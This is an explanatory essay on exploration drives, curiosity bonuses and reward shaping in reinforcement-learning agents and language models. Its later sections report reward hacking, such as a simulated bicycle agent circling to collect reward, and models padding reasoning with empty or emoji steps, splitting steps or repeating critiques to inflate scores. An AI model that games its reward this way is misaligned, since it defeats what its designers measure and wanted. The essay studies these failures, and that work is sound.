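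Easy trials are useful because the agent needs some successes to learn from. A robot that can build a six-part tower only once in a hundred tries will see mostly collapses, whatever it changes. With a two-part tower that stands about half the time, it can soon tell a good release from a bad one. Once the small tower always stands, the robot has little left to learn from it and should move on to something harder.

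Even a small penalty can discourage a learner from trying things. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Christensen, 2026) describes simulations that added a small, avoidable penalty for exploratory actions. The best strategy remained the same, but the agents settled on worse ones.

### Staying curious through failure

An agent that explores only as a means might give up too soon. The AI that wanted thunder stopped flashing its monitor after two failures, and most exploration involves far more failures than that. An independent drive to explore seems more robust.

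To answer this objection, Yudkowsky calculates how long an agent would persevere if it expected discoveries to be rare but very valuable. Suppose it is 98% confident that curiosity produces a major discovery about once in a thousand tries. If this belief is false, curiosity never produces one. Each failure is then only weak evidence against the belief, because a failure was likely either way. After n failures in a row, the agent's confidence should be:

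0.98 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.98 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.02)

The first term is the probability that the belief is true and every try has failed anyway. The 0.02 is the probability that the belief is false, in which case failure was certain. After 416 failures, 0.999ⁿ is about 0.66, so the agent's confidence is 0.647 / (0.647 + 0.02), or 97%.

Whether it should continue also depends on how much a discovery is worth. The last column below gives the expected payoff of one more try, assuming a discovery is worth 10,000.

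| Failures in a row | Confidence that curiosity pays | Expected payoff of the next try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 9.8 |
| 416 | 97% | 9.7 |
| 1,694 | 90% | 9.0 |
| 6,086 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 8,483 | 1% | 0.1 |

If each try lowers the agent's utility by 1, the agent will give up after about 6,000 failures. Giving up at that point is unlikely to be a mistake, since if the agent's belief were true, it would fail that many times in a row only about once in 440 cases.

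Because of the same patience, an agent that was wrong about curiosity would waste some 6,000 tries before it found out. If it expected a discovery only once in a million tries, its confidence would fall to 10% only after about six million failures. The method can match the persistence of a drive, but the agent will stop at a sensible point only if it has a sensible estimate of how often exploration succeeds.

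### Telling a machine that curiosity pays

A young AI would not have the experience to make this estimate, so Yudkowsky proposes that its programmers supply the belief by "affirmation". They would tell the AI that curiosity leads to discoveries, and the AI would treat their statement as evidence.

In his example, the AI starts out giving this claim a 10% chance of being true. It expects the programmers to affirm a true claim 90% of the time and a false one once in 10,000 times. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the claim is true in 10,000, and the programmers affirm it in 9,000 of those. It is false in the other 90,000, and they affirm it in 9 of those. If the AI hears the affirmation, its confidence should rise from 10% to 9,000 / 9,009, or 99.9%.

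The affirmation is persuasive because the programmers would hardly ever make it falsely. If they affirmed false claims 1% of the time, there would be 900 misleading worlds instead of 9, and the AI's confidence would rise only to 91%. Yudkowsky therefore warns programmers not to exaggerate. If one in five of the claims they call 99% certain turns out to be false, the AI will learn to treat "99%" as 80%.

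He made up these numbers for illustration, but they show how an affirmation differs from an installed drive. The programmers want the AI to be curious because they expect curiosity to be useful, and an affirmation gives the AI the same reason. As it gains experience, it can confirm the claim, learn which kinds of exploration are most useful, or discover that the programmers were wrong. An AI that began with no trust in its programmers would be harder to help, since it might discount their reassurances as well.

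### Is similarity enough?

Ben Goertzel offered a different account in 2008. He suggested that play would emerge in any sufficiently intelligent system with goals that are very hard for it. The system replaces a hard goal, G, with an easier one, G1, and reasons as follows:

- Achieving G leads to reward.
- G1 is similar to G.
- So achieving G1 probably leads to reward.

For example, chess resembles military strategy, and roughhousing resembles fighting. On this account, play doesn't require a body, so a machine that only proved theorems could play by proving easier theorems.

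The conclusion is false for the stacking robot. A scrap tower gives it nothing it wants, however closely the tower resembles a correct stack. Practice makes sense only if the robot instead concludes that working on G1 will make it better at achieving G.

Similarity to the goal is an unreliable guide to what will help a robot learn. A tower of blocks glued together looks just like a finished stack but teaches the robot nothing about stacking, while squeezing a rubber ball might help it control its grip. In the playroom simulation, dropping one toy in the bin closely resembled the goal of getting two toys in, but Kumar and colleagues' robot practised with the brush instead because it predicted that sweeping would help more.

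Still, similarity can be good evidence that practising one task will help with another. Tasks that involve the same movements or rules often call on the same skills, so an agent with little experience might reasonably start with an easier version of its real task. Goertzel recognised that the agent must judge similarity in a way that picks out useful practice. The agent can use similarity to guess at causal links, but it should drop a guess if its performance on the real task doesn't improve.

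*Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents built on language models learn unfamiliar games, found that changing a game's layout or characters could slow an agent's learning even when the rules stayed the same. Such an agent may fail to recognize that an easy game is good practice for a harder one that looks different.

### Exploration learned from task reward

Several experiments have tested whether agents will learn to explore when training rewards them only for doing a task. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model to choose among three levers with different, unknown chances of paying out. The odds stayed fixed for a number of rounds and then changed. They scored the agent from 0, for choosing at random, to 1, for knowing the best lever from the start.

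When the odds lasted for 30 rounds on average, the agent scored 0.70, better than the 0.61 scored by Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method. When the odds changed after every round, its score fell to 0.04 because nothing it learned stayed useful. Cutting its memory from 1,024 tokens (units of recorded experience) to 32 reduced its score to about zero. Recurring structure and memory both seem necessary, as one would expect if exploration helps only when the agent can remember what it found and use it again.

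The researchers had also expected the agent to need a long horizon, in which training credits its choices with rewards from later rounds. In the lever game, the agent explored about as well without this credit. In a harder game, where it had to find its way across a grid, the credit raised its score from 0.41 to 0.67.

The lever result makes it less clear that such agents explore as a means. Training that counts only the current round gives an agent no reason to give up reward now to gain more in later rounds. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's reward estimates vary almost randomly when it has little experience, so it tries different levers. If so, its exploration was useful without being an instrumental goal. The agent had also trained on records of random play, so it never had to learn from its own choices that exploring helps.

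Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) come closer to the stacking robot's problem in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. They gave a language model up to three attempts at the same task, let it write notes after a failure, and credited its moves in earlier attempts with part of the reward from later ones. The table compares this method with the strongest one they tested that rewarded each attempt separately.

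| Task | Separate rewards: solved on first attempt | Separate rewards: solved within three | Shared rewards: solved on first attempt | Shared rewards: solved within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop, a simulated online shop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and the shop, the agent trained on shared rewards did worse on its first attempt and much better by its third. The robot makes the same trade when it gives up 40 attempts in order to practise. A moderate weight on later attempts worked best in Sokoban and the shop, and a higher weight worked best in Minesweeper.

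The agent's success also depended on what it remembered. In Minesweeper, it solved 80.5% of games when it kept only its notes on earlier attempts, compared with 69.5% when it kept only a full record of its moves. Christensen similarly found that agents encouraged to explore saw more of their environment but needed memory to turn this into reward.

Training on task reward can also make agents explore less. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to explore simulated environments and measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions they discovered. Ordinary task training raised one small model's task success rate from 23% to 74% but lowered the share it discovered from 28.5% to 18.8%. Adding a separate reward for exploration, a kind of installed incentive, improved both its exploration and its task success.

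These results probably differ because the training rewarded different things. Jiang and colleagues used the same small model, but they let it benefit later from what it discovered. In ordinary task training, each attempt is separate, so the model has less to gain from exploring. Task reward can teach an agent to explore, but only if exploring earns more of that reward during training.

Some models explore well when simply asked to. In Ye and colleagues' test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the important features, and its notes raised a smaller model's success rate at tasks by 8.6 percentage points. The experiment can't show which part of Claude's training was responsible. A little exploration can be worse than none. When two versions of the smaller model explored for only ten steps, the model that used their notes succeeded less often.

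People still seem to experiment more freely than many of these systems do. *Learn2Play Bench* reports that humans tried more varied strategies from one game to the next, while the agents more often repeated what had already worked.

### When machines can copy skills

Gwern Branwen argues that many machines will have little need for play. A robot cat, unlike a kitten, could start with a copy of a trained cat's neural network. It would need only a short time to adjust to its own body, especially if the network had been trained on many slightly different simulated bodies. Robots could also pool their experience, so that each learned from what the others had tried.

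In the stacking example, a lone robot with 50 attempts should not practise. But if 40 such robots each made one practice attempt, pooled the results, and learned as much from them as one robot would from 40 attempts, each could expect about 39 correct stacks (49 × 0.8) from its remaining attempts. The robots would have practised as a group without any one of them doing anything that looked like play.

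Copying a skill doesn't explain how the first machine acquired it. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* lists several possible sources, including simulations, recordings of people and a large fleet of working robots. Even robots that have to explore might not look curious. Each could commit completely to one theory of how the world works, and the fleet could learn from which robots succeeded and which failed.

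Play would still be useful where a machine faced something that no other machine had met and no simulation had captured. Kumar and colleagues gave a real robot general skills and let it practise where it would use them. The robot had to put a ball on a sloping table, which meant learning to put down a ring first and place the ball inside it. After one to three hours of practice, its average success rate at this task rose from zero to 80%. Experience from elsewhere might have shortened this practice, but a person or another machine would first have had to discover that the ring could hold the ball in place.

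### How closely this resembles animal play

An agent that values play only as a means could behave much like a playing animal. It might repeat an action with small variations, choose safe settings, try easier versions of a hard task, and investigate things for no obvious reason. It would also tend to play more when it had a long future ahead. Branwen similarly suggests that young animals are more curious than old ones because they have more time to benefit from what they learn.

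This process doesn't require the pleasure people take in satisfying their curiosity, and that pleasure isn't always a guide to what is useful. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* gives the example of students who may enjoy the story of Thor throwing lightning bolts but find the mathematics of lightning dull, though the mathematics is far more useful. An agent guided by the value of information would prefer the mathematics if it expected to use it.

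Such an agent would also stop playing once it had nothing useful left to learn. The same essay describes a hypothetical AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It tries new recipes for a million years, until any further improvement would be negligible, and then eats only the best version forever. A person would get bored and try something else. The stacking robot would leave the side bench for good when further practice would lose it more stacks than it gained, even if it had just found a new way to make a tower fall.

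## How designers install a drive to explore, practise or play

A robot that practises only as a means has to predict that practice will lead to more correct stacks. Many learning programs cannot predict this. They repeat whatever has earned reward, so they have nothing to repeat until they earn some. A robot arm that drops almost every part may never complete a stack by accident, so it may never learn that stacking earns reward.

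Training language models presents the same difficulty. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that a model learning to reason usually receives reward only for its final answer, after a long series of steps in which one early mistake can spoil the rest.

The standard remedy is to pay the learner for exploring as well as for the task:

total reward = task reward + weight × bonus

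The weight sets how much exploration counts compared with the task. Training pushes the learner to increase the total reward, so it will explore even if it doesn't predict that exploring helps with the task. The designers made that prediction and installed a drive to explore. They still have to decide what the bonus should reward, and the usual choices can go wrong in different ways.

### Novelty counts

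The oldest and simplest bonus pays the learner for doing what it has seldom done. The training program counts how often the learner has taken action a in state s, and pays less as the count N rises:

bonus = 1 / √N(s, a)

The agent receives a novelty bonus of 1 for its first try at a new grip, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. The bonus shrinks without the designer having to remove it, and the task reward increasingly determines what the agent does.

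Counting works only if the learner meets the same situation more than once. If the robot's state is a camera image, no two images will match exactly, so every count will stay at 1 and the bonus will never fall. Designers can group similar images and count the groups, but if the groups are too broad, the bonus fades before the robot has explored much.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, ran into this second problem with language models. They summarised each chain of reasoning as a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and counted how many fell into each. Most chains landed in the same cell or in neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished new lines of reasoning from old ones.

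*Count Counts* (2025) keeps the idea of counting but uses a neural network to estimate how novel each step is. According to the paper, a bonus spread over nearly every step encourages aimless exploration, so the method ignores isolated spikes of novelty and keeps longer novel stretches. It also scales the bonus so that it can't outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

### Prediction error

A designer can avoid counting by paying for surprise. The learner predicts what will happen next, and the bonus grows with its mistake:

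bonus = (what happened − what the learner predicted)²

This draws the learner toward whatever it doesn't yet understand. As its predictions improve, the bonus shrinks.

Some things never become predictable, however. Suppose a loose wire makes a lamp beside the side bench flicker at random, and the lamp is on half the time the robot looks. If "on" counts as 1 and "off" as 0, the best prediction is 0.5. That is always wrong by 0.5, so every look earns the squared error, 0.25, no matter how long the robot watches. Looking at a scrap block whose behaviour it has fully learned earns nothing, so the robot ends up watching the lamp. Researchers often call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imaginary agent that keeps watching static.

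After giving up on counting, Dai and colleagues built a bonus from a language model's surprise at its own answers. They took the probability the model had assigned to each of the T words or word fragments in an answer, and averaged the logarithms:

bonus = −(1/T) × sum of log P(word, given the words before it)

An answer that the model considered unlikely may be original or nonsense. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If a bizarre wrong answer also earned a bonus of 3, its total would be 2, and the model would learn to write bizarre answers. Dai and colleagues therefore cap the bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward, and usually lower its weight as training goes on.

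With a cap of one half and a weight of 1, a surprising correct answer earns up to 1.5, while a surprising wrong one still earns −0.5. A confident wrong answer might get a bonus of only 0.1, for a total of −0.9. The model therefore loses most from confident mistakes and gains most from correct answers it had thought unlikely. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for school students, the method raised scores by about 3 points over standard training. Under standard training, a model's confidence also gradually stopped matching whether its answers were right, and the method reduced this problem.

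The same researchers also measured surprise by training several estimates of value on different samples of the model's experience and giving a bonus where the estimates differed. This should work better for the lamp, because estimates trained on enough flickers will all be close to 0.5, even though no one can predict the next flicker. But many curiosity bonuses require extra networks alongside the learner, which *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes as a significant complication at the scale of language models.

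### Learning progress

In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more direct way round the noise, which was to pay for getting better at predicting:

bonus = earlier prediction error − later prediction error

The lamp now gives a reward of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Scientific American's *The Point of Pointless Behaviors* gives the example of an unfamiliar smartphone button that turns on a light. Each press helps the user predict the light better, so the button is attractive for a while. The attraction fades once the user knows what the button does.

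The same bonus can reward improvement in a skill. The roboticists Adrien Baranes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer let a jointed arm choose points to reach for on a table top. The arm received a larger reward for a target if it had improved at reaching it since its last try. It therefore concentrated on movements it was learning, and left alone those it had mastered or could not yet manage.

More recent work applies the idea on a larger scale. *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) describes a learner that switches between whole tasks according to its progress on each and the energy each consumes. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), agents built on language models predict their own learning progress and use the predictions to choose among many goals.

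Progress is harder to measure than error. Suppose the robot compares its success rate over ten tries with its rate over the previous ten. If its chance of success stays at 50%, the two rates will still differ by 20 percentage points or more about half the time. A robot that gains 1.5 percentage points from each practice attempt improves by only 15 points over ten tries, so it can easily mistake chance variation for learning. Using more tries makes the measurement more accurate but slower.

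A bonus for improvement can fail when progress starts slowly, too. If practice did nothing for the robot's skill until its fortieth attempt, the first 39 would earn no bonus and the robot would probably move on. And if the bonus rewards gains without penalizing losses, an agent can earn it twice by letting a skill lapse and then relearning it.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent can influence its future. It is higher in states where the agent's choice of actions makes more difference to what happens next:

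empowerment(s) = max over ways of choosing actions of I(actions; resulting state)

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits an observer would learn about the result from knowing the actions. When the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach within a chosen number of steps. If the robot holds a part that it can put down in any of eight places, its empowerment one step ahead is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If its arm is jammed, its empowerment is zero. The flickering lamp adds nothing to its empowerment, because the robot has no control over it.

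The idea resembles one the psychologist Robert W. White proposed in the late 1950s, that people and animals seek competence in affecting their surroundings. In Scientific American's example, a toddler waving a toy happens to hit a button in a car, hears the door lock clank, and keeps pressing until she can produce the clank at will. In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Andrew Barto and colleagues built simulated agents that behaved similarly. The agents practised causing striking events, stored each success as a skill, and learned new tasks faster than agents without such skills.

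But an agent that wants empowerment for its own sake wants to keep its options open, and most tasks require it to use them up. Once the robot has placed its part in a stack and can't remove it, the eight possibilities are gone. If the weight on the bonus is high enough, the robot will hold the part above the bench indefinitely. Calculating empowerment also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible action sequences multiplies with every step the agent looks ahead.

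### The stacking robot with a bonus

The stacking robot shows how much depends on what the engineers reward. As before, it starts with a 20% success rate and learns only from practice. Each practice attempt adds 1.5 percentage points until the rate reaches 80%. A correct stack earns a reward of 1.

If the engineers also give the robot a reward of 1 for each practice attempt, it will keep practising after it has mastered stacking and never stack a part. A real attempt earns at most 0.8 on average, even at full skill. Over 100 attempts, practising throughout earns 100, while practising 40 times and then stacking 60 times earns 40 + 48 = 88.

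The engineers could lower the reward to 0.5. They could instead reward only improvement, at 60 times the gain in the success rate. Each practice attempt would then bring a reward of 60 × 0.015 = 0.9 until the robot reached 80%, and nothing after that. The table shows what each robot does if it plans the whole run to maximise its total reward.

| Robot | With 100 attempts | With 50 attempts | If stacks become worthless |
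|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Practises 40 times, makes 48 stacks | Practises 18 times, makes 15 stacks | Does not practise |
| 1 per practice attempt | Practises 100 times, makes none | Practises 50 times, makes none | Practises for ever |
| 0.5 per practice attempt | Practises 40 times, makes 48 stacks | Practises 35 times, makes 11 stacks | Practises for ever |
| 0.9 per attempt that improves its skill | Practises 40 times, makes 48 stacks | Practises 40 times, makes 8 stacks | Practises until mastery, then stops |

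The two milder bonuses do no harm when the robot has plenty of time, but they make it practise too much when time is short, because they stay the same however few attempts remain. If the engineers measure improvement on scrap, the bonus for improvement will also lead the robot to master working on scrap, even when that does nothing for its work on real parts.

A bonus is useless at best for a robot that plans this well, but it can help one that looks only at its next attempt. Without a bonus, a real attempt earns 0.2 and practice earns nothing, so the robot never practises and makes 20 stacks in 100 attempts. With a bonus for improvement, practice earns 0.9, which is more than any real attempt, so the robot practises 40 times and then makes 48 stacks. It still wants something that its engineers value only as a means, but it makes more than twice as many stacks for them.

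### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, made a general problem out of such cases. They separate the reward that guides a learner from the standard by which someone judges its life. The standard is a fitness function, F, which gives a score to the agent's whole history, h. It can represent evolutionary success or a designer's goal. The optimal reward is then:

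r* = the reward r that maximises the average of F(h), when the agent learns from r

The average covers all the environments the agent might face. The candidates include a reward made from F itself, so the optimal reward can never do worse than the designer's own goal. The researchers wanted to know when it does better.

In their first experiment, a simulated agent lived on a six-by-six grid with a box in each of two corners. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped once the box was fully open, so the agent had to open a box and eat at the next step. Its fitness was the amount it ate. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and averaged the results over 200 environments.

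In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward still favoured opening them, because it gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, so it already knew how to reach and open them when food arrived. Other rewards made the agent keep the boxes open even more, but it then spent less time eating.

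The second experiment produced a much larger difference. An agent searched for worms in a small grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the agent ate it, another appeared at the end of a different one. The agent could not see a worm until it reached the same square. The researchers considered a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently:

bonus = 1 − 1/c

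where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place.

| What the agent was rewarded for | Weight on eating | Weight on the bonus | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent with the designer's own goal did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned as if its current view contained everything relevant, so it got stuck expecting food where it had found food before, even when it had just looked there. The bonus moved it on to places it had neglected, although it still expected food in the wrong places.

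Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, made the worm visible and varied how far ahead the agent could plan, from 0 to 9 steps. With no planning, the agent moved at random whatever its reward. With 8 steps or more, it could always plan a path to the worm, and no bonus improved on rewarding the designer's goal alone. In between, the bonus helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two steps further.

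Another experiment with hidden worms compared the forgetful agent with one that kept track of where it had already looked. The agent that kept track ate 0.115 worms per step, while the forgetful agent ate 0.075 with the best bonus and almost none without one. A drive to explore therefore made up for much of the missing memory, but not all of it.

Sometimes the best drive is the opposite of curiosity, an aversion to what the agent cannot predict. In one environment, the shortest way to the food led through a dark room, where the agent could not tell two squares apart. With the designer's goal as its reward, it kept entering and leaving on the same side, because it predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward penalised prediction error heavily and added a small bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried, so that it would learn about the rest of its world. With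 this reward, the agent took the long way round and ate 0.090 worms per step instead of 0.014. The same reward worked well in a second environment, where a fan blew the agent back.

The worlds in these experiments were tiny, so the researchers could find good rewards by trying many candidates. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead gave a method for adjusting the reward during the agent's life. The experiments show that a limited agent can serve its designer better by pursuing something other than the designer's goal. They give much less guidance about which reward to install in a large system, since the right drive depended on exactly what the agent could not do. Bonuses that provably leave the goal unchanged would not have been enough, because the agent needed a lasting change in what it pursued.

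Singh and colleagues also conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. Evolution favoured both eating and play because they tended to lead to offspring, though eating did so more directly. Their conclusion holds for why these behaviours evolved, but not necessarily for an agent's own reasons for eating or playing.

### Motives that need no expected reward

The drives described so far all work through reward. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, argues that a drive need not work this way. He distinguishes between motives that an agent has because it expects a reward and motives that its architecture (the organisation of its parts) generates directly.

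Engineers could give the stacking robot a rule that whenever it sees an unfamiliar block, it adopts the goal of finding out whether the block will balance. The robot would then plan how to find out, perhaps by fetching a flat surface first, but it would not expect a bonus for doing so because there is none.

This is more than a reflex, because the automatic response is to adopt a goal, which the robot can then pursue in many different ways. Yudkowsky's adding machine had only fixed responses to particular numbers and no goal. This also differs from a planning robot with a bonus. If that robot learned that its engineers had switched off the bonus, it would have no reason to continue, but a motive that never depended on a bonus would remain.

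The robot behaves as if it received a reward for achieving whatever goals it acquires, but it does not calculate or predict one, so describing it this way does not help explain how it works. It is harder to tell whether a trained neural network uses a reward or only behaves as if it did. Training with a bonus may leave the network with a tendency to explore, which it may follow without estimating any reward.

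### Agents that invent their own goals

Some agents set their own goals and find it rewarding to approach them. Researchers call these agents "autotelic", and the arm that chose its own targets was an early example. Language models make such agents easier to build because the models can propose goals in words. They don't necessarily choose the goals a person would, as *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports.

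In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues put thirteen agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours each. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but no task or score. The agents built towers, drew patterns, bowled the rock at cubes and tested how throwing worked. One surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way around it without touching the ground. Another spent most of its time making pictures and never climbed onto a raised platform.

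Afterwards, these agents generally did better than newcomers at four measurable tasks, such as building the tallest tower in a fixed time. Much of the benefit came from their written notes. When the researchers deleted the notes on a technique, the agents did worse at the task that required it, and deleting a false belief made them do better.

This looks like play, and it was useful, but each of the thirteen agents had started with a file describing it as curious, easily bored and interested in learning. Those few sentences took the place of a numerical bonus. The agents' later gains don't show that they played in order to improve, since no one had told them a test was coming.

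### Should programmers install their means as ends?

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky sets a rule against much of this. He writes that there is "never any valid reason" to turn one of the programmers' instrumental goals into a terminal goal of the machine. The machine should want the thing for the same reason the programmers do.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine whose terminal goal is to benefit people. Its programmers may want it to spend its early years improving itself instead of helping whoever is nearby. He says it would be a mistake to make self-improvement a separate terminal goal that outweighs helping people. The programmers should instead work out why they want the machine to improve and tell it the reason, which is that a more capable machine will be able to help people more. If they can't find an honest chain of reasons that produces the right behaviour, he says they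 can at least tell the machine that the behaviour will eventually benefit people. The machine can check that claim later, which it couldn't do with a terminal goal.

Yudkowsky was writing about machines that can reason from beliefs, such as the belief that neglected corridors are good places to look. In the worm experiment, the agent with only its designer's goal ate 1.1 worms, while the agent with an added drive ate 408.7. But the first agent had nowhere to store such a belief, so the comparison doesn't test the rule for the machines he meant. For those machines, the planning experiment supports him, because the bonus stopped helping once the agent could plan far enough ahead. Singh and colleagues cite a similar conclusion about evolution by Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels: a creature that fully understood the world would leave the most descendants if it wanted only descendants, but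 one with less understanding does better if it also wants food and sex.

"Never install a drive" is therefore too strong as a rule for all machines. Every real agent has some limitation, and a weak learner may lose most of its performance if its designer refuses to install any drive. But each drive suits a particular weakness in a particular range of environments. The robot with only 50 attempts practised too much because its bonus did not depend on the time left, and the same bonus would handicap a robot that learned to plan.

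A designer can also treat the drive as temporary, as Dai and colleagues do when they lower the weight of their bonus during training. The engineers could reward the stacking robot for improvement while it can plan only its next attempt. Once it can plan a whole run, they could stop this reward and tell the robot that practice leads to more correct stacks.

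## When rewarding a means changes what the agent pursues

Engineers often reward a learner for steps toward its goal as well as for reaching it. A robot that gets a small reward for lifting a part, and a little more for holding it over the stack, has useful feedback long before it first stacks a part correctly. But it may get more reward from these steps than from completing the stack.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It was rewarded for the part of each circle that took it toward the goal and wasn't penalised for the rest.

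A lecture by Toryn Klassen, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), gives a small example of the problem. Four places lie in a row, with a goal worth 100 beyond the last. Every step between places has a reward of -1, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so an agent with unlimited time can earn more by going back and forth, gaining 1 every two steps, than by reaching the goal.

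### Potential-based shaping

The obvious repair is to charge the agent 3 for each step back. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalised this idea in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, as a rough measure of how promising it is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives:

bonus = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

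Here γ is the discount factor from the Bellman equation. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Adding this bonus does not change which policies are best, whatever potentials the designer picks.

To see why, suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. After discounting, its bonuses add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. The sum collapses like a telescope, and after T steps only two terms remain:

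total bonus = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence because it is in s₀ before it does anything. The bonus therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With γ = 1, the proof still works if every attempt eventually ends in a state whose potential is zero.

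In Klassen's example, the four places can have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4. Going forward and back loses 2 in total, just as it did before the designer added any bonus.

Ng and colleagues also showed that for any other kind of added bonus, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy score best. A designer who knows the environment may still be able to use one safely. For example, the stacking robot's bonus for improvement changed its plan when it had 50 attempts, but not when it had 100. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

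Potentials act more like beliefs than like additional goals. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Eric Wiewiora proved that, for several learning algorithms, a learner that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but uses the potentials as its initial estimates of value. Experience can correct those estimates, much as it can correct the affirmations that Yudkowsky proposed.

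The best potential is therefore an accurate estimate of value. In the earlier stacking example, with γ = 0.9, a part on the bench had a value of 0.54 and a part in the robot's grip had a value of 0.8. If the engineers use these values as potentials, the reward is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.54 = 0.18 for a successful lift and −0.54 for a dropped part. A lift succeeds 75% of the time, so the average reward for trying one is zero. The reward for waiting a step is −0.054 if the part is on the bench and −0.08 if the robot is holding it. The best action always has an average reward of zero and every other action has a lower average, so the robot can choose well by looking only one step ahead.

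Engineers who already knew these values would hardly need to train the robot, so in practice they guess them. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid on which about 80% of its moves went as intended. The researchers estimated that it would need five steps to cover four squares, so they gave a state four squares from the goal a potential of −5.

### Paying language models for reasoning steps

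Developers of language models have also tried rewarding progress. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models on mathematics problems. A second network scored each step of the reasoning, and they added these scores to the reward for a correct answer.

One small model solved 24.9% of the test problems before training and 30.6% after training that rewarded only correct answers. When step scores were added to the reward, it solved only 11.2% after one pass through the training data. It learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually steps that were a single word or an emoji. In one solution, a step that read only "nothing" scored 0.13, and the solution's total reached 146.

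Gao and colleagues restored the accuracy to 30.7% by rewarding differences between the scores of neighbouring steps. This resembles potential-based shaping, except that they subtracted the later score from the earlier one instead of the reverse. The sum still telescopes, leaving only the score of the first step, so it is bounded and padding can't increase it. But the model writes that first step, so Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply.

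*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) comes closer to the theorem's form. Its method rewards a step for raising the estimated chance of a correct answer. Most steps don't noticeably change that estimate and would earn nothing, so the method also gives them some credit for a change that soon follows.

Other ways of combining step scores have created new loopholes. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the average step score made up 40% of the reward, and models split simple operations into extra sub-steps to raise the share of correct steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum of the step scores with the lowest score, so adding steps does not increase the reward. But one version of the training happened to penalise answers with more steps, and the model learned to write its whole answer as a single step.

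The problem also affects models that judge other models' work. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned reward for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, and its reward for them rose while its reward for the final outcome fell. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that every component developers add to a reward gives the model something new to exploit.

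### Conflating reward with value

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which a small reward for a means leads to the worst possible behaviour. The agent does not simply do the task as a person would and collect some extra reward on the way.

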